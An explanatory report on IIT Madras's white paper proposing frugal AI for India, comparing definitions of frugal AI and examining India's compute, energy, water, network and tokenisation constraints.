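# IIT Madras's "A Frugal AI Framework for India"

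## What did IIT Madras propose, and who is behind it?

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* is a white paper on how India should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Frugal AI, broadly, means AI that does a useful job with as little computing, energy, data and money as possible. Two bodies at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), a public engineering university in Chennai, put the framework forward: the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) and the Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. The university's director, V. Kamakoti, released the paper at an industry conclave on AI governance, and the press reported the release on 19 November 2026.

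According to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026), researchers at IIT Madras want India to end its over-reliance on large, resource-intensive AI models. They propose smaller, specialised and multilingual systems that suit its public needs and limited infrastructure. Their Responsible Frugal AI Framework aims for the most public value from the least computing, energy and money. It remains unclear who wrote the paper, whom it addresses, and whether it contains costings, targets or a timetable.

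Those missing details matter because the thesis as reported is compatible with quite different policies. Someone could accept it and still want India to train its own large model, while using small ones wherever they are good enough. Someone else could read it as advice to stop spending public money on large models at all. The milder reading fits the reported wording better, since "over-reliance" suggests that some reliance is acceptable, but the two readings would lead to very different budgets.

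The framework may have been released a few weeks before it made the news. On 22 October 2026 the Hindi daily Jagran reported, in *IIT मद्रास का बड़ा कदम* ("IIT Madras's big step"), that Kamakoti had spoken at a conference called AI Governance 2026 and promised a different white paper, on AI's effect on jobs, the retraining of workers and global standards. The director also called for affordable AI when speaking to a news agency on the sidelines. The similar names suggest that this was probably the same conclave at which the framework was released, which would date the release to October.

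The "frugal AI model" in the Deccan Chronicle headline is an approach, as in "business model", rather than a piece of software that can be downloaded. IIT Madras also makes AI models in the software sense. Two months earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026) covered four that a centre at the university had developed with AI4Bharat, a group that specialises in Indian-language AI. They handle speech recognition, speech generation, machine translation and the conversion of images of text into editable text. The framework favours specialised multilingual tools like these, but they are separate from it.

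### The two bodies and their backers

CeRAI is the older of the two. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state in India's central government, inaugurated it on 27 April 2023, according to India Today NE's *IIT Madras launches the Centre for Responsible AI with Google's funding*. It researches the ethical and responsible development of AI, starting with India. Google gave $1 million and was the first "platinum" member of the consortium that supports CeRAI, according to The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023). CeRAI also lists the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson as a platinum member. At the launch, IIT Madras named several working partners, including NASSCOM (the Indian software industry's trade association) and CMC Vellore (a medical college and hospital).

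The Wadhwani School followed in 2024, to bring the university's AI work together. It is named after Sunil Wadhwani, the alumnus who endowed it, and it houses the university's eighteenth and newest department. That department was to start with fifteen full-time faculty members, which AskIITM's *About Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI (WSAI)* describes as the largest AI department in any of the 23 Indian Institutes of Technology. CeRAI is now part of the school, and DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI’s role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit* calls it a "virtual interdisciplinary research centre". The computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran heads both. The joint proposal therefore comes from overlapping groups under the same leadership, and the two names on it should not count as independent endorsements.

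Most of CeRAI's earlier output concerned fairness, testing and oversight. CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* describes eight reports and tools that Kamakoti and Ravindran launched at a conclave in October 2025. They included a proposal for reporting AI incidents in India, a study of how algorithms manage delivery riders and drivers, a dataset for detecting Indian stereotypes in AI output, and a tool for testing chatbots with more than 400 test cases. The frugal AI paper looks like a step into industrial strategy, adding the question of which AI systems India should build to CeRAI's work on how to supervise them.

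Google's grant does little to explain why the paper urges India to rely less on very large models, since Google sells access to some of the largest in the world (although it also publishes small ones). The university's own interests align more clearly with the paper's argument. In StratNews Global's *In AI, India Focusing On Small Models With Big Impact*, Kamakoti argued for small language models that are "useful over fancy" and described work with the company Ziroh Labs on Kompact AI, a platform for running models on ordinary processors. A national shift towards small models would benefit that work. This is a reason to give more weight to evidence from people with no stake in the answer, though it does not make the argument wrong.

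### What a university white paper can do

This white paper is an argument by university researchers, and no ministry has to adopt it, cost it or reply to it. A government white paper, by contrast, usually sets out the government's own policy or intentions. The school publishes white papers from time to time. Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI's *Whitepapers* lists one on public participation in AI development from December 2024 and one on voluntary self-regulation from April 2025.

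The paper has no authority, but it is more likely to get a hearing than that suggests, because CeRAI works closely with the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's programme for subsidising computing and funding Indian AI models. The two jointly organised an event on AI safety and governance in Chennai in December 2025, which the government's Press Information Bureau announced in *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025). The event led up to the India–AI Impact Summit of 2026, for which Ravindran chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. CeRAI was one of the government's "knowledge partners" at the summit, DT Next reported. People who could act on the paper already know the people who issued it, but they may not act on it, since the same government also pays for the training of large Indian models.

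### What makes a model large

Ravindran had already made much of the white paper's case in a 2025 guest column for *Shaastra*, IIT Madras's science magazine. The column, written with Krishnan Narayanan, co-founder of the research organisation itihaasa, was about what kinds of models India should build. Both the column and the white paper rely on a few technical terms.

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs the model over an enormous body of existing text and compares its predictions with what came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a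 probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. After each batch of text, the computer shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and it repeats this until the improvement is no longer worth the expense.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The model computes probabilities for possible next pieces of text, and the system picks a piece, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again. An answer of 500 pieces takes about 500 rounds.

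Size drives the cost of both stages. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every piece of training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for every piece of output. Take a model of 2 billion parameters and another of 100 billion, and train each on a trillion pieces of text. The small one needs roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations and the large one 6 × 10²³, fifty times as many. The same factor of fifty then applies to every answer. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the small model fills 4 gigabytes of memory, which a good phone can hold, while the large one fills 200 gigabytes and needs several GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs. (Some large models use only a part of their parameters for each piece of text. That cuts the arithmetic but does little for the memory.)

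Training a model is mostly a one-off expense, but inference costs money with every request, so in a country of India's size it can end up costing more than training. An interviewee in Shaastra said that anyone who builds a large language model for a billion people is "going to go bankrupt" on training and inference together, while a small model that fits on a phone can spread like any other app. But putting the model on the phone moves part of the cost to the phone's owner, who supplies the memory and electricity, and many of the people a public service most needs to reach own cheap phones.

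The "pieces" of text are tokens, and companies usually charge for the use of their models by the token. A token may be a whole word or part of one. Ravindran and Narayanan compare three languages in *AI models for India* to show why the division matters. The English sentence "The cat sat on the mat" splits neatly into six words. Tamil marks grammatical case with suffixes, so "book" is *puttakam* as a subject, *puttakattai* as an object and *puttakattin* in "of the book". A token that captures only the stem loses the word's role in the sentence. In Hindi, a phrase of several words often carries the meaning. For example, *khel raha hai* means "is playing", and a split after *khel* can hide that the action is ongoing.

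The example is simplified, since working systems seldom split text by grammatical rules. They usually build a vocabulary of frequent fragments from a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, Tamil and Hindi words are split into more and shorter fragments. The practical conclusion still holds, and is arguably stronger, because more tokens per sentence mean more rounds of inference, a longer wait and a higher bill for the same content. Ravindran and Narayanan expect a good method of splitting to reduce training costs and inference time "dramatically", though they give no figure.

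### Small, frontier and open

A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose text model, today usually with tens of billions of parameters or more. A small language model (SLM) runs on modest hardware. There is no agreed parameter count that separates the two, and a model once considered large can now count as small.

One Indian proposal, the "F-minus strategy" reported by ThePrint, measures AI models against the frontier, meaning the most capable general models at a given moment. A government would first work out the least capable model that can do a given task, then choose among the adequate models by cost, reliability, fit with local languages and ease of auditing. The example is paperwork in the income tax department, where a small model trained on India's tax rules would supposedly serve better than a general frontier model. The proposal states the frugal idea clearly, but someone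 has to establish the minimum for each task, and an official who sets it too low will learn of the mistake only after it affects taxpayers.

The maker of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers and sells access, while the maker of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download and run under the terms of its licence. In June 2026, the United States government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos and Fable models. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model would have kept working under such an order. According to Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026), the order set off a debate in India about whether the country needs its own models, and some participants argued for making small language models the first priority.

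An open model, however, is not necessarily small or Indian. In November 2026, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* described a plan by Sarvam AI, an Indian company to which the government had given preferential access to GPUs, to offer inference on open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Critics asked whether a company with public support should build a business on foreign models. The episode illustrates a difficulty for the frugal case, since the cheapest way to build a working system may be to start from a model that India had no part in making.

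### The case Ravindran and Narayanan made in 2025

Their column is the best available guide to the thinking of the two bodies' leaders, although it is unclear how much of it went into the white paper. They begin by arguing that India should build its own foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) for critical areas such as national security, healthcare and governance, but can rely on global models for less sensitive purposes.

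Cost is the obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models were then attracting wide attention in the industry, had said it needed more than a trillion tokens to train its base model. Ravindran and Narayanan expect a dataset that large to be slow and expensive to assemble, especially if people must also curate it and make it safe for Indian use. They therefore see the immediate opportunity in small models for narrow, well-defined tasks. A developer would derive one from a larger global model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a modest set of specialised examples. The system could also use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages in an organisation's own documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This lets a small model draw on facts that its parameters do not hold.

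They claim that a narrow system is easier to control, so its developers can build in safeguards that fit Indian culture and law. They also claim that it needs less computing, answers faster and uses less energy. The efficiency claim follows almost directly from having fewer parameters. The claim about control is more of a hope. A narrower task does give a tester less to check, but the column contains no evidence that small models follow instructions or stay within safeguards more dependably than large ones.

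The two writers acknowledge that small models "often lack the nuanced understanding and reasoning capabilities of their larger counterparts". They look to research to close the gap, including distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. They also wrote that even the latest systems struggled with truly novel questions, citing simple reasoning tasks as evidence, but frontier models have since moved far beyond that. This progress weakens their argument in one way, because doing without frontier models now means giving up more capability, but it also helps their argument by giving distillation better models to imitate.

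The column leaves the problem of India's dependence on foreign developers unresolved. A small Indian model made from a foreign developer's large one, or trained on its answers, only moves that dependence to an earlier stage. The dependence is fairly mild if the large model is open-weight, since nobody can take the copy back. But the next improvement still has to come from whoever can afford to train the next large model.

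Much of the rest of the column concerns what the state should supply, which may be its most distinctive part. India runs shared digital systems for identity (Aadhaar) and payments (the Unified Payments Interface), on which private firms build services. Ravindran and Narayanan want the same for AI: common datasets, computing and training tools, a marketplace for fine-tuning and a registry to track models in important sectors. They want test sets written originally in Indian languages, because translated English tests miss how people speak. They also want investment in Indian chips and data centres. A single small model may cost little, but the public groundwork that would let hundreds of organisations build good ones is a large undertaking, and any account of the plan's frugality should include its cost.

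They proposed small models and domain-specific applications to provide "immediate value while the country works towards more ambitious goals", not to replace large models. If the white paper had dropped those more ambitious goals, that would be a real change of position, but the reported complaint about over-reliance does not show that it has. The column does not use the word "frugal". Others were already using it, notably the Frugal AI Hub at Cambridge Judge Business School, which had published its own white paper on the idea.

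## What does "frugal AI" mean, and how could it be measured?

The word "frugal" came to AI from product design. Since the 2000s, management researchers have written about frugal innovation, which means making products that do a job well enough at a much lower price, usually for customers who could not afford the standard version. A well-known example is the portable electrocardiograph that GE's engineers in Bangalore designed for small clinics. It sold for less than half the price of a conventional machine, and much of the saving came from leaving out features the clinics did not need. The designers first had to work out what the clinics did need, and the same step is the hard part of frugal AI.

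Jaideep Prabhu, who advises the Frugal AI Hub, co-wrote two books on frugal innovation. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the 2012 book dealt with developing countries such as India and the 2015 book with Western economies. The earlier book is called *Jugaad Innovation*, after a Hindi word for an improvised fix. By contrast, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by five contributors at IIT Madras, argues that frugal AI should be an "advanced" innovation rather than a "grassroots" one. People put grassroots innovations together from spare parts without formal science, while engineers design advanced ones methodically to meet a set requirement with a tested safety margin.

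### Three definitions

The Frugal AI Hub defines frugal AI by four pillars. Resource efficiency means using less energy, computing power, data and money over the whole life of a system. Sustainability means a smaller carbon footprint; accessibility and inclusion mean wider access through lighter models; and impact and scalability mean growth without massive spending on infrastructure. None of the four includes a check on whether the task needs AI. The Hub came closer to such a check in its work with the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which serves UN agencies. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Frugal AI* (2026), UNICC's data chief, Anusha Dandapani, asks what each deployment costs, what it changes, and whether it advances the organisation's mandate. An agency could answer all three questions well without working out what a simpler alternative would cost.

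The same four headings appear in a UNESCO glossary entry on frugal AI, next to the phrase "doing more with less" across compute, energy, data and capital. Climate Group's *London calling* (2026) quotes that phrase from the Hub's website. Ravindran and his co-writers cite the glossary to show that their framework fits UNESCO's position. But one wording probably derives from the other, so the entry adds little independent support. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which they also cite, is better evidence. It urges states to make sure that AI developers favour methods that use less data and energy.

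France has a narrower and stricter definition. AFNOR, the French standards body, published AFNOR Spec 2314 in June 2024 on the initiative of Ecolab, an innovation unit in the environment ministry. The document is an agreement among the more than one hundred people who worked on it, not a French standard. Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), the official English summary, sets three conditions for a frugal service. Someone must have shown that the service needs AI and that no solution using less energy would meet the same objective. The producer, the provider and the client must all follow good practices that reduce environmental harm. The uses must "aim to remain within planetary boundaries", which are nine global limits covering areas such as climate change, fresh water and species loss.

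The definition covers energy and materials, not money. In the full text, AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, the working group also leaves out social and ethical questions and takes no position on whether AI is useful in fields such as health. The condition about planetary boundaries seems almost impossible to test, because there is no agreed way to work out what share of the world's freshwater limit a single AI system, such as a tax chatbot, may use.

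Later documents build on the Spec. Greentech Innovation's *Kit d'engagement IA frugale* lists good practices that organisations can adapt and cite in their own AI charters. CEN-CENELEC's European technical report, *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI's environmental impacts more generally, including its energy consumption.

The World Bank prefers the term "small AI", which its *Small AI, big impact* defines as "affordable, accessible, and context specific" AI that works with small datasets and runs on ordinary phones or laptops. This definition covers money, data, and the user's device and connection, but does not treat energy and carbon separately. It includes no test of whether AI is needed, although the Bank advises starting from a clearly defined local problem, such as a single crop disease. The Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) uses the same idea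 but puts more emphasis on places with limited infrastructure and skills.

"Runs on" is a loose phrase, though. One of the Bank's examples is a Ghanaian company that sends farmers local weather forecasts by text message. A basic phone can display a forecast but cannot compute one, so an application that needs little computing power on the farmer's phone may still need a lot on the servers behind it.

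Rori, another of the Bank's examples, shows how the definitions differ. It is a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana use through WhatsApp. The Bank puts its cost at about $5 per pupil per year and its benefit at an extra year of schooling. That makes it a model case of small AI, and it does well on the Cambridge pillars of access and scale. In France, however, its provider could not yet call it frugal. The provider would first have to show that something less energy-intensive, perhaps a printed workbook, would not achieve the same result, and then account for the servers.

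"A Frugal AI Framework for India" borrows from all of these. It recommends that public bodies log their use of computing, memory, energy, water and data, as well as their spending in rupees, which is more than any of the three definitions lists. It also recommends that officials try a rule, a decision guideline or a form before an AI model, in line with France's position on need.

### Efficient, green and merely cheap

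AFNOR defines an efficient AI system as one that uses known techniques to reduce its energy and material needs while still performing well enough. Green AI has no single meaning. Orange, the French telecoms company, defines it as getting results without using more computation, while Ravindran and colleagues associate it mainly with lower energy use and emissions. Cheap AI costs the buyer little, but it can still require a lot of computing if the seller subsidises the price to win customers.

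Suppose a state office has a chatbot that tells students whether they qualify for a scholarship. Its engineers have shrunk the model, it runs on hydroelectric power, and each answer costs almost nothing, so it passes as efficient, green and cheap. But eligibility depends only on family income, age and marks, which a short form with three fixed rules could check. The chatbot therefore fails both the French test and the white paper's, because nobody has shown that the job needs AI. Challenge Data's *Frugal AI Guide* says more generally that a solution can meet its specification without being frugal, because the specification itself may be excessive.

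AFNOR also distinguishes efficiency, which is relative to output (for example, energy per answer), from frugality, which concerns total energy use. The distinction matters at India's scale because a service can become more efficient every year while its total energy use keeps rising.

### "Maximum value, minimum resources"

The white paper reportedly aims to get the most value from the least resources. Sathiaseelan's *Frugal AI*, a set of slides from the Cambridge hub, gives nearly the same aim. Nobody can follow this formula literally, because the least a service can use is nothing, and it would then deliver no value.

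In general, a planner cannot optimise two quantities at once and has to fix one of them. Write *m* for a candidate system, Q(*m*) for the quality of its work and C(*m*) for its cost. The planner can then

- minimise C(*m*), subject to Q(*m*) ≥ *q*, where *q* is the lowest acceptable quality; or
- maximise Q(*m*), subject to C(*m*) ≤ *B*, where *B* is the budget.

Here are three invented systems for a farmers' helpline, with invented figures.

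| System | Correct answers (Q) | Cost per 1,000 answers (C) | Correct answers per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 unit | 700 |
| B | 85% | 4 units | 213 |
| C | 92% | 20 units | 46 |

Given the same systems, a planner who wants the lowest cost for at least 80% correct answers would choose B, while one who wants the highest quality for 25 units would choose C. The level of *q* matters just as much, because it largely determines which system is chosen. At 65%, the cheapest adequate system is A. At 90% it is C, which costs twenty times as much, and at 95% no system is adequate.

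The two forms agree if the budget equals the cost of the cheapest adequate system. With 4 units to spend, B is again the best choice. But a department that starts from its budget rarely knows that cost, and tends to buy the best system it can afford.

All three systems lie on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on both quality and cost. A fourth system that gave 80% correct answers at 6 units would lie off it, because B is both better and cheaper. Ravindran and colleagues can promise low cost and high quality "without trading off one against the other" only in the sense of replacing a system like the fourth with one like B. Choosing among A, B and C always requires a trade-off, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that every model design involves trade-offs.

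"A Frugal AI Framework for India" has a usable rule for actually choosing a model, which takes the fixed-requirement form. The best design is the one on the front that meets the declared requirement with the least computing and memory. But the paper also refers to maximising "social value per rupee and per joule", which is a different rule and gives a worse result. A easily wins on that ratio, even if its wrong answers cause some farmers to lose a crop. A ratio sets no minimum standard, so it is safe only for comparing systems that already meet the requirement.

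AFNOR would class much of this as efficiency, which it defines as taking the need as given and optimising the means. Frugality, by its definition, sets the resource limit first and has people accept a result they judge sufficient. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Engagement Kit for Frugal AI* describes resource constraints as "paramount over performance objectives". The white paper goes part of the way towards this, since it recommends that teams check that a requirement is necessary before setting it. Under AFNOR's approach, a team that finds no frugal solution should reconsider how much accuracy it needs. That is reasonable for film recommendations but much less so for tuberculosis screening. For essential services, the white paper's order, in which the need is set before the resource limit, seems better.

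The cost C also has several parts. *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Violos, Diamanti and colleagues, 2025) lists data, computation, energy, money and model size among the things to reduce, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. AFNOR warns of data centres that use more water for cooling to save electricity. To compare two such centres with one figure, someone has to decide how many litres of water are worth a kilowatt-hour.

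### Who decides what is good enough?

People who need a ration card or a pension usually cannot go elsewhere if a government chatbot is poor, as a private company's customers can, and the department that saves money by accepting a lower *q* does not suffer the consequences of the wrong answers. The white paper offers some protection by requiring a team to declare its performance bar before it chooses a model, which makes it harder to fit the bar to a favourite system. But the seven-point checklist does not require anyone outside the team to approve the bar. An obvious addition would be approval by an outside body that includes users.

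One reasonable minimum is the service people get now. AFNOR recommends a similar comparison for environmental effects, between a world with the AI service and a credible alternative without it. The developer of a driving assistant, for example, must compare it with an average present-day car, not one from the 1980s. For a helpline, the comparison would be with the existing staff's error rate and callers' current waiting time. If many callers never get through, even system A might be an improvement.

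A speech project in Karnataka shows how much depends on the setting. The Cambridge hub and IIIT Dharwad, an Indian university, built an offline tool for the Soliga, a forest community whose language has no standard script. The team had only five hours of recordings. Part of the tool detects a few health words, such as "doctor" and "medicine", to help callers navigate a health hotline. Sathiaseelan reports an F1 score of 0.84, which combines the share of these words the tool catches with the share of its detections that are correct. If the two shares are equal, the tool misses about 16 of every 100 such words. That may be acceptable if a missed word sends the caller to a person, but not if the call drops.

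Suppose system B scored its 85% on a test of 200 questions. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 80% to 90%, so B only just meets a minimum of 80%. This is one reason for the "verified margin" in the white paper. An average can also hide a failure. If B answers 93% correctly in the language of three quarters of callers and 61% in the language of the rest, its average is still 85%. Ravindran and colleagues want results for each language and user group, and B would fail on that basis.

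A good test result doesn't establish a system's public value. Meters measure energy and invoices record spending in rupees, but public value depends on what would have happened without the service, sometimes years later, and on how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The group that drafted the French Spec faced a version of this problem. Two participants from Schneider Electric, Le Pape-Gardeux and Kluska, recall that an AI system meant to save carbon is easy to judge, because its own emissions can be subtracted from the savings. In healthcare or finance, a system's benefits and emissions have no common unit, and the scope of the assessment was one of the group's most intense debates.

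UNICC uses operational stand-ins instead, such as shorter backlogs and access in more languages. These are practical but can mislead. For example, an office can clear its backlog by rejecting applications faster.

### What the existing tools measure

The Cambridge hub's first white paper includes a self-assessment that firms can use to rate how they apply frugal AI to their data centres and their work with partners. Its later framework with UNICC, *From Total Cost of Ownership to Social Impact*, has three levels: financial and energy costs, return on investment, and alignment with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The cost level is the most concrete, but the largest costs can be unexpected. Dandapani found that integration, staff training, governance reviews and security audits cost more than hardware and software. Using a smaller model does little to reduce those larger costs.

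Most energy tools cover much less. CodeCarbon measures the electricity a program uses while it runs and converts it into emissions. Green Algorithms estimates both from the running time and the type of machine. EcoLogits estimates the footprint of requests to commercial models, including the manufacture of the hardware, but relies on many assumptions because the companies disclose little. These tools supply part of C but not Q, because none of them records whether the answers were good.

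The estimates also vary widely. Challenge Data cites a range of 0.42 to 1.79 watt-hours per request for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. It also scales up measurements from small models in proportion to size, and estimates that a model like GPT-4 would use 160 watt-hours for a 200-token answer, about ninety times the top of the published range. The models differ, and simple scaling is crude, but estimates this far apart can't be used to rank services.

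AFNOR's method is the most complete of these on the environmental side. It gives the yearly impact of an AI system as

*ax* + *b* + *cy*

where *a* is the impact of one request, *x* the number of requests in the year, *b* the impact of training and other fixed items, *c* that of one retraining and *y* the number of retrainings. Failed training runs count too. A provider who wants to call a service frugal must publish figures for climate change, use of minerals and metals, and energy, along with the good practices it follows and a list of likely harmful side effects. The results can only rank one system against another, and they depend on data that suppliers of closed models may refuse to give. The good practices themselves rest on opinion. The working group had no agreed indicators of frugality, so its members voted on how much each of 31 practices would help and how hard it would be to adopt.

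The formula does show one danger of efficiency gains. If engineers halve *a* and the lower price triples *x*, the impact of the requests rises by half. Economists call such an increase in use a rebound effect. The white paper would therefore set an absolute ceiling on resources for every frugal programme, on the principle that "efficiency gains that are spent on volume are not frugality". That goes too far for a public service in India. If a helpline uses 50% more energy because three times as many farmers can now reach it, the government may have wanted that extra use. A ceiling makes sense only after someone has decided how many people the service should reach.

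## Which limits on AI in India does the proposal respond to?

The available chips, electricity, water, phones, networks and language data limit how many people an Indian public service can reach. Deccan Chronicle refers to India's "infrastructure constraints", which could cover most of these. The government's Economic Survey of 2026 also described a "frugal AI" path that puts applications and efficient use of resources ahead of frontier models, as Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues note in *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026). Some of these limits are much tighter than others, and a smaller model does not ease all of them.

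### Computing

By March 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had signed up 38,231 GPUs from 14 data-centre companies, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity jumps 4-fold since 2020 to 1,500 MW*. Companies bid to supply the chips, and approved users rent them at an average of ₹65 an hour (about $0.70). Startups, researchers and universities can apply, but government bodies are the largest group. They had 78 of the 190 projects approved by then, and startups and small firms had 46, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

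Ministers say ₹65 an hour is about a third of the global average, which is roughly right for the most important chips. The Nvidia H100, widely used to train large models, cost approved users ₹92 an hour in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* puts the global market rate at about ₹259, so the H100 price was 36% of it. Much of the discount comes from low bids. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives an average winning bid of about ₹115, which leaves a subsidy of around ₹50 an hour.

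The headline GPU count warrants some caution. In June 2025, suppliers had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs then approved (Outlook Business, *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*). In February 2026, the electronics minister promised 20,000 more within a week (Republic World, *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week*, 2026), but the official count in late March was still 38,231.

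The limit on computing is severe for training frontier models but fairly mild for training much smaller ones. The American company xAI had 100,000 GPUs in a single cluster in 2024, while India's are spread over many companies' sites, so no single training run could use them all. Still, if an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (6 × 10²³ operations) takes about 417,000 GPU-hours, or about ₹38 million at the subsidised price. A run a thousand times larger, which is nearer to frontier scale, would cost about ₹38 billion, more than a third of the Mission's budget of ₹103.7 billion. It would also occupy the entire pool for fifteen months, even if every chip were an H100.

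There may even be too little demand for the chips India has. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026, and the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity abroad. By August it had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool could deliver that in about ten days. The total may leave out the 20 foundation models the government supports separately, but it is still no sign of a queue. In the next round of bidding, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government itself will buy five years of use in advance.

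### Power and water

Indian data centres had a capacity of about 1,575 megawatts (MW) in August 2026, up from 375 MW in 2020, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres* (2026). That is less than 1% of the country's installed power capacity. Actual use is lower. ThePrint reported that a government secretary told a committee in March that data centres were drawing about 1,020 MW. This comes to roughly 9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, which fits the estimate of 0.5% of national electricity use in Tripathi and colleagues' paper better than the 13 TWh, or 0.8%, in Malik and Elango's *Why India must plan for AI data centres’ energy and water footprint* (2026).

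The forecasts differ far more. The secretary expected data centres to need 4 to 5 gigawatts (GW) in four to five years, while the Central Electricity Authority, which advises the government on power, estimates 17 GW by 2031–32. The power ministry expects AI data centres alone to add 26.3 GW by the same year, against a national peak of just over 380 GW, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026). The ministry's figure had nearly doubled since March. BTW Media points out that it is based on projects developers have proposed to state authorities, and developers do not build everything they propose. Malik and Elango expect 57 TWh by 2030, or 2.6% of India's electricity demand.

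Data centres can overload a city's power supply even if they use only a small share of the country's electricity. Mumbai had over 766 MW of the roughly 1,600 MW of data-centre capacity operating in India in 2025, by Knight Frank's count, and most of the rest is in a few other places, including Chennai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and the Delhi region. In April 2026 the Central Electricity Authority urged Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Tamil Nadu to add power supply so that a surge in data-centre demand would not disrupt a whole state, according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts* (2026).

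The water figures are much less reliable. The usual estimate for India's data centres is 150 billion litres in 2025, rising to 358 billion by 2030, and BBC's *India's data centre boom confronts a looming water challenge* repeats it. Tripathi and colleagues attribute the 150 billion to a market research firm. They also cite 560 billion litres for all the world's data centres, which would mean that India uses more than a quarter of the water with, by their figure, about 1.2% of the capacity. That is hard to believe unless the two estimates measure different things.

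Other estimates are far lower. Deccan Herald quotes an environmental group's figure of up to 37.5 billion litres a year. Malik and Elango say a 100 MW site with evaporative cooling can use about 800,000 litres a day. At that rate, 1,500 MW would use 4.4 billion litres a year on site, excluding the water that power stations use. Operators do not have to report their water use, so nobody can determine which estimate is right. India has 18% of the world's people and 4% of its water, and water is a real concern in particular cities, but the national estimates are too uncertain to support a policy on model size.

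### Phones and networks

India had about 1.02 billion internet subscribers in 2025, up from 0.8 billion in 2020, in a population of about 1.5 billion. This count overstates access because a person with two SIM cards can be counted twice, and understates it because families share phones. It also doesn't distinguish smartphones from basic handsets, or steady connections from ones that drop every few minutes, and these differences matter more for a public service than the total.

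The amount of data people can afford is probably not the main obstacle. The average Indian user consumed about 25 gigabytes of mobile data a month in 2024, compared with 19 worldwide. Compressed speech needs about 24 kilobits a second, so 25 gigabytes would carry more than a thousand hours of two-way conversation. But the people with the least data are often the ones a welfare helpline is meant to serve.

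Delay is a bigger problem for a voice service. The phone sends the caller's speech to a server, where one model turns it into text, a second writes an answer and a third turns the answer into speech to send back. People in conversation usually leave a gap of about a fifth of a second between turns, so even a two-second wait feels long, and callers start to repeat themselves or hang up.

A slow network delays the answer when it can't keep up with the speech. At 24 kilobits a second, the phone can send the sound while the caller is still talking, and the network adds little delay beyond the travel time. At 12 kilobits a second, a ten-second question takes twenty seconds to arrive, so the caller waits at least ten seconds after speaking before any model can finish its work. If the connection drops packets, the system can resend the missing sound, which adds delay, or carry on without it, in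 which case "do not spray" may reach the speech recogniser as "spray".

### Why Hindi and Tamil take more tokens

Language adds a further limit, because developers build most tokenisers (the programs that divide text into tokens) from large samples of mainly English text, usually by a method called byte-pair encoding. The usual standard for storing text uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi or Tamil character. The tokeniser's vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its set size, which is about 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o. Because the sample is mostly English, common English words soon become single tokens.

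The counts below show how many tokens make up the question "Where is the water?" at three stages of this joining, with each vowel sign counted as a character.

| Stage | English: Where is the water? | Hindi: पानी कहाँ है? | Tamil: தண்ணீர் எங்கே? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes only | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Every character has a token | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Every word has a token | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A tokeniser whose vocabulary contains whole English words but only single Hindi and Tamil characters splits the English version into 5 tokens, the Hindi into 13 and the Tamil into 14. If its vocabulary contained whole words in all three languages, the English version would have the most tokens. The extra tokens in Hindi and Tamil come from the tokeniser's sample and vocabulary, not from any inefficiency in the languages.

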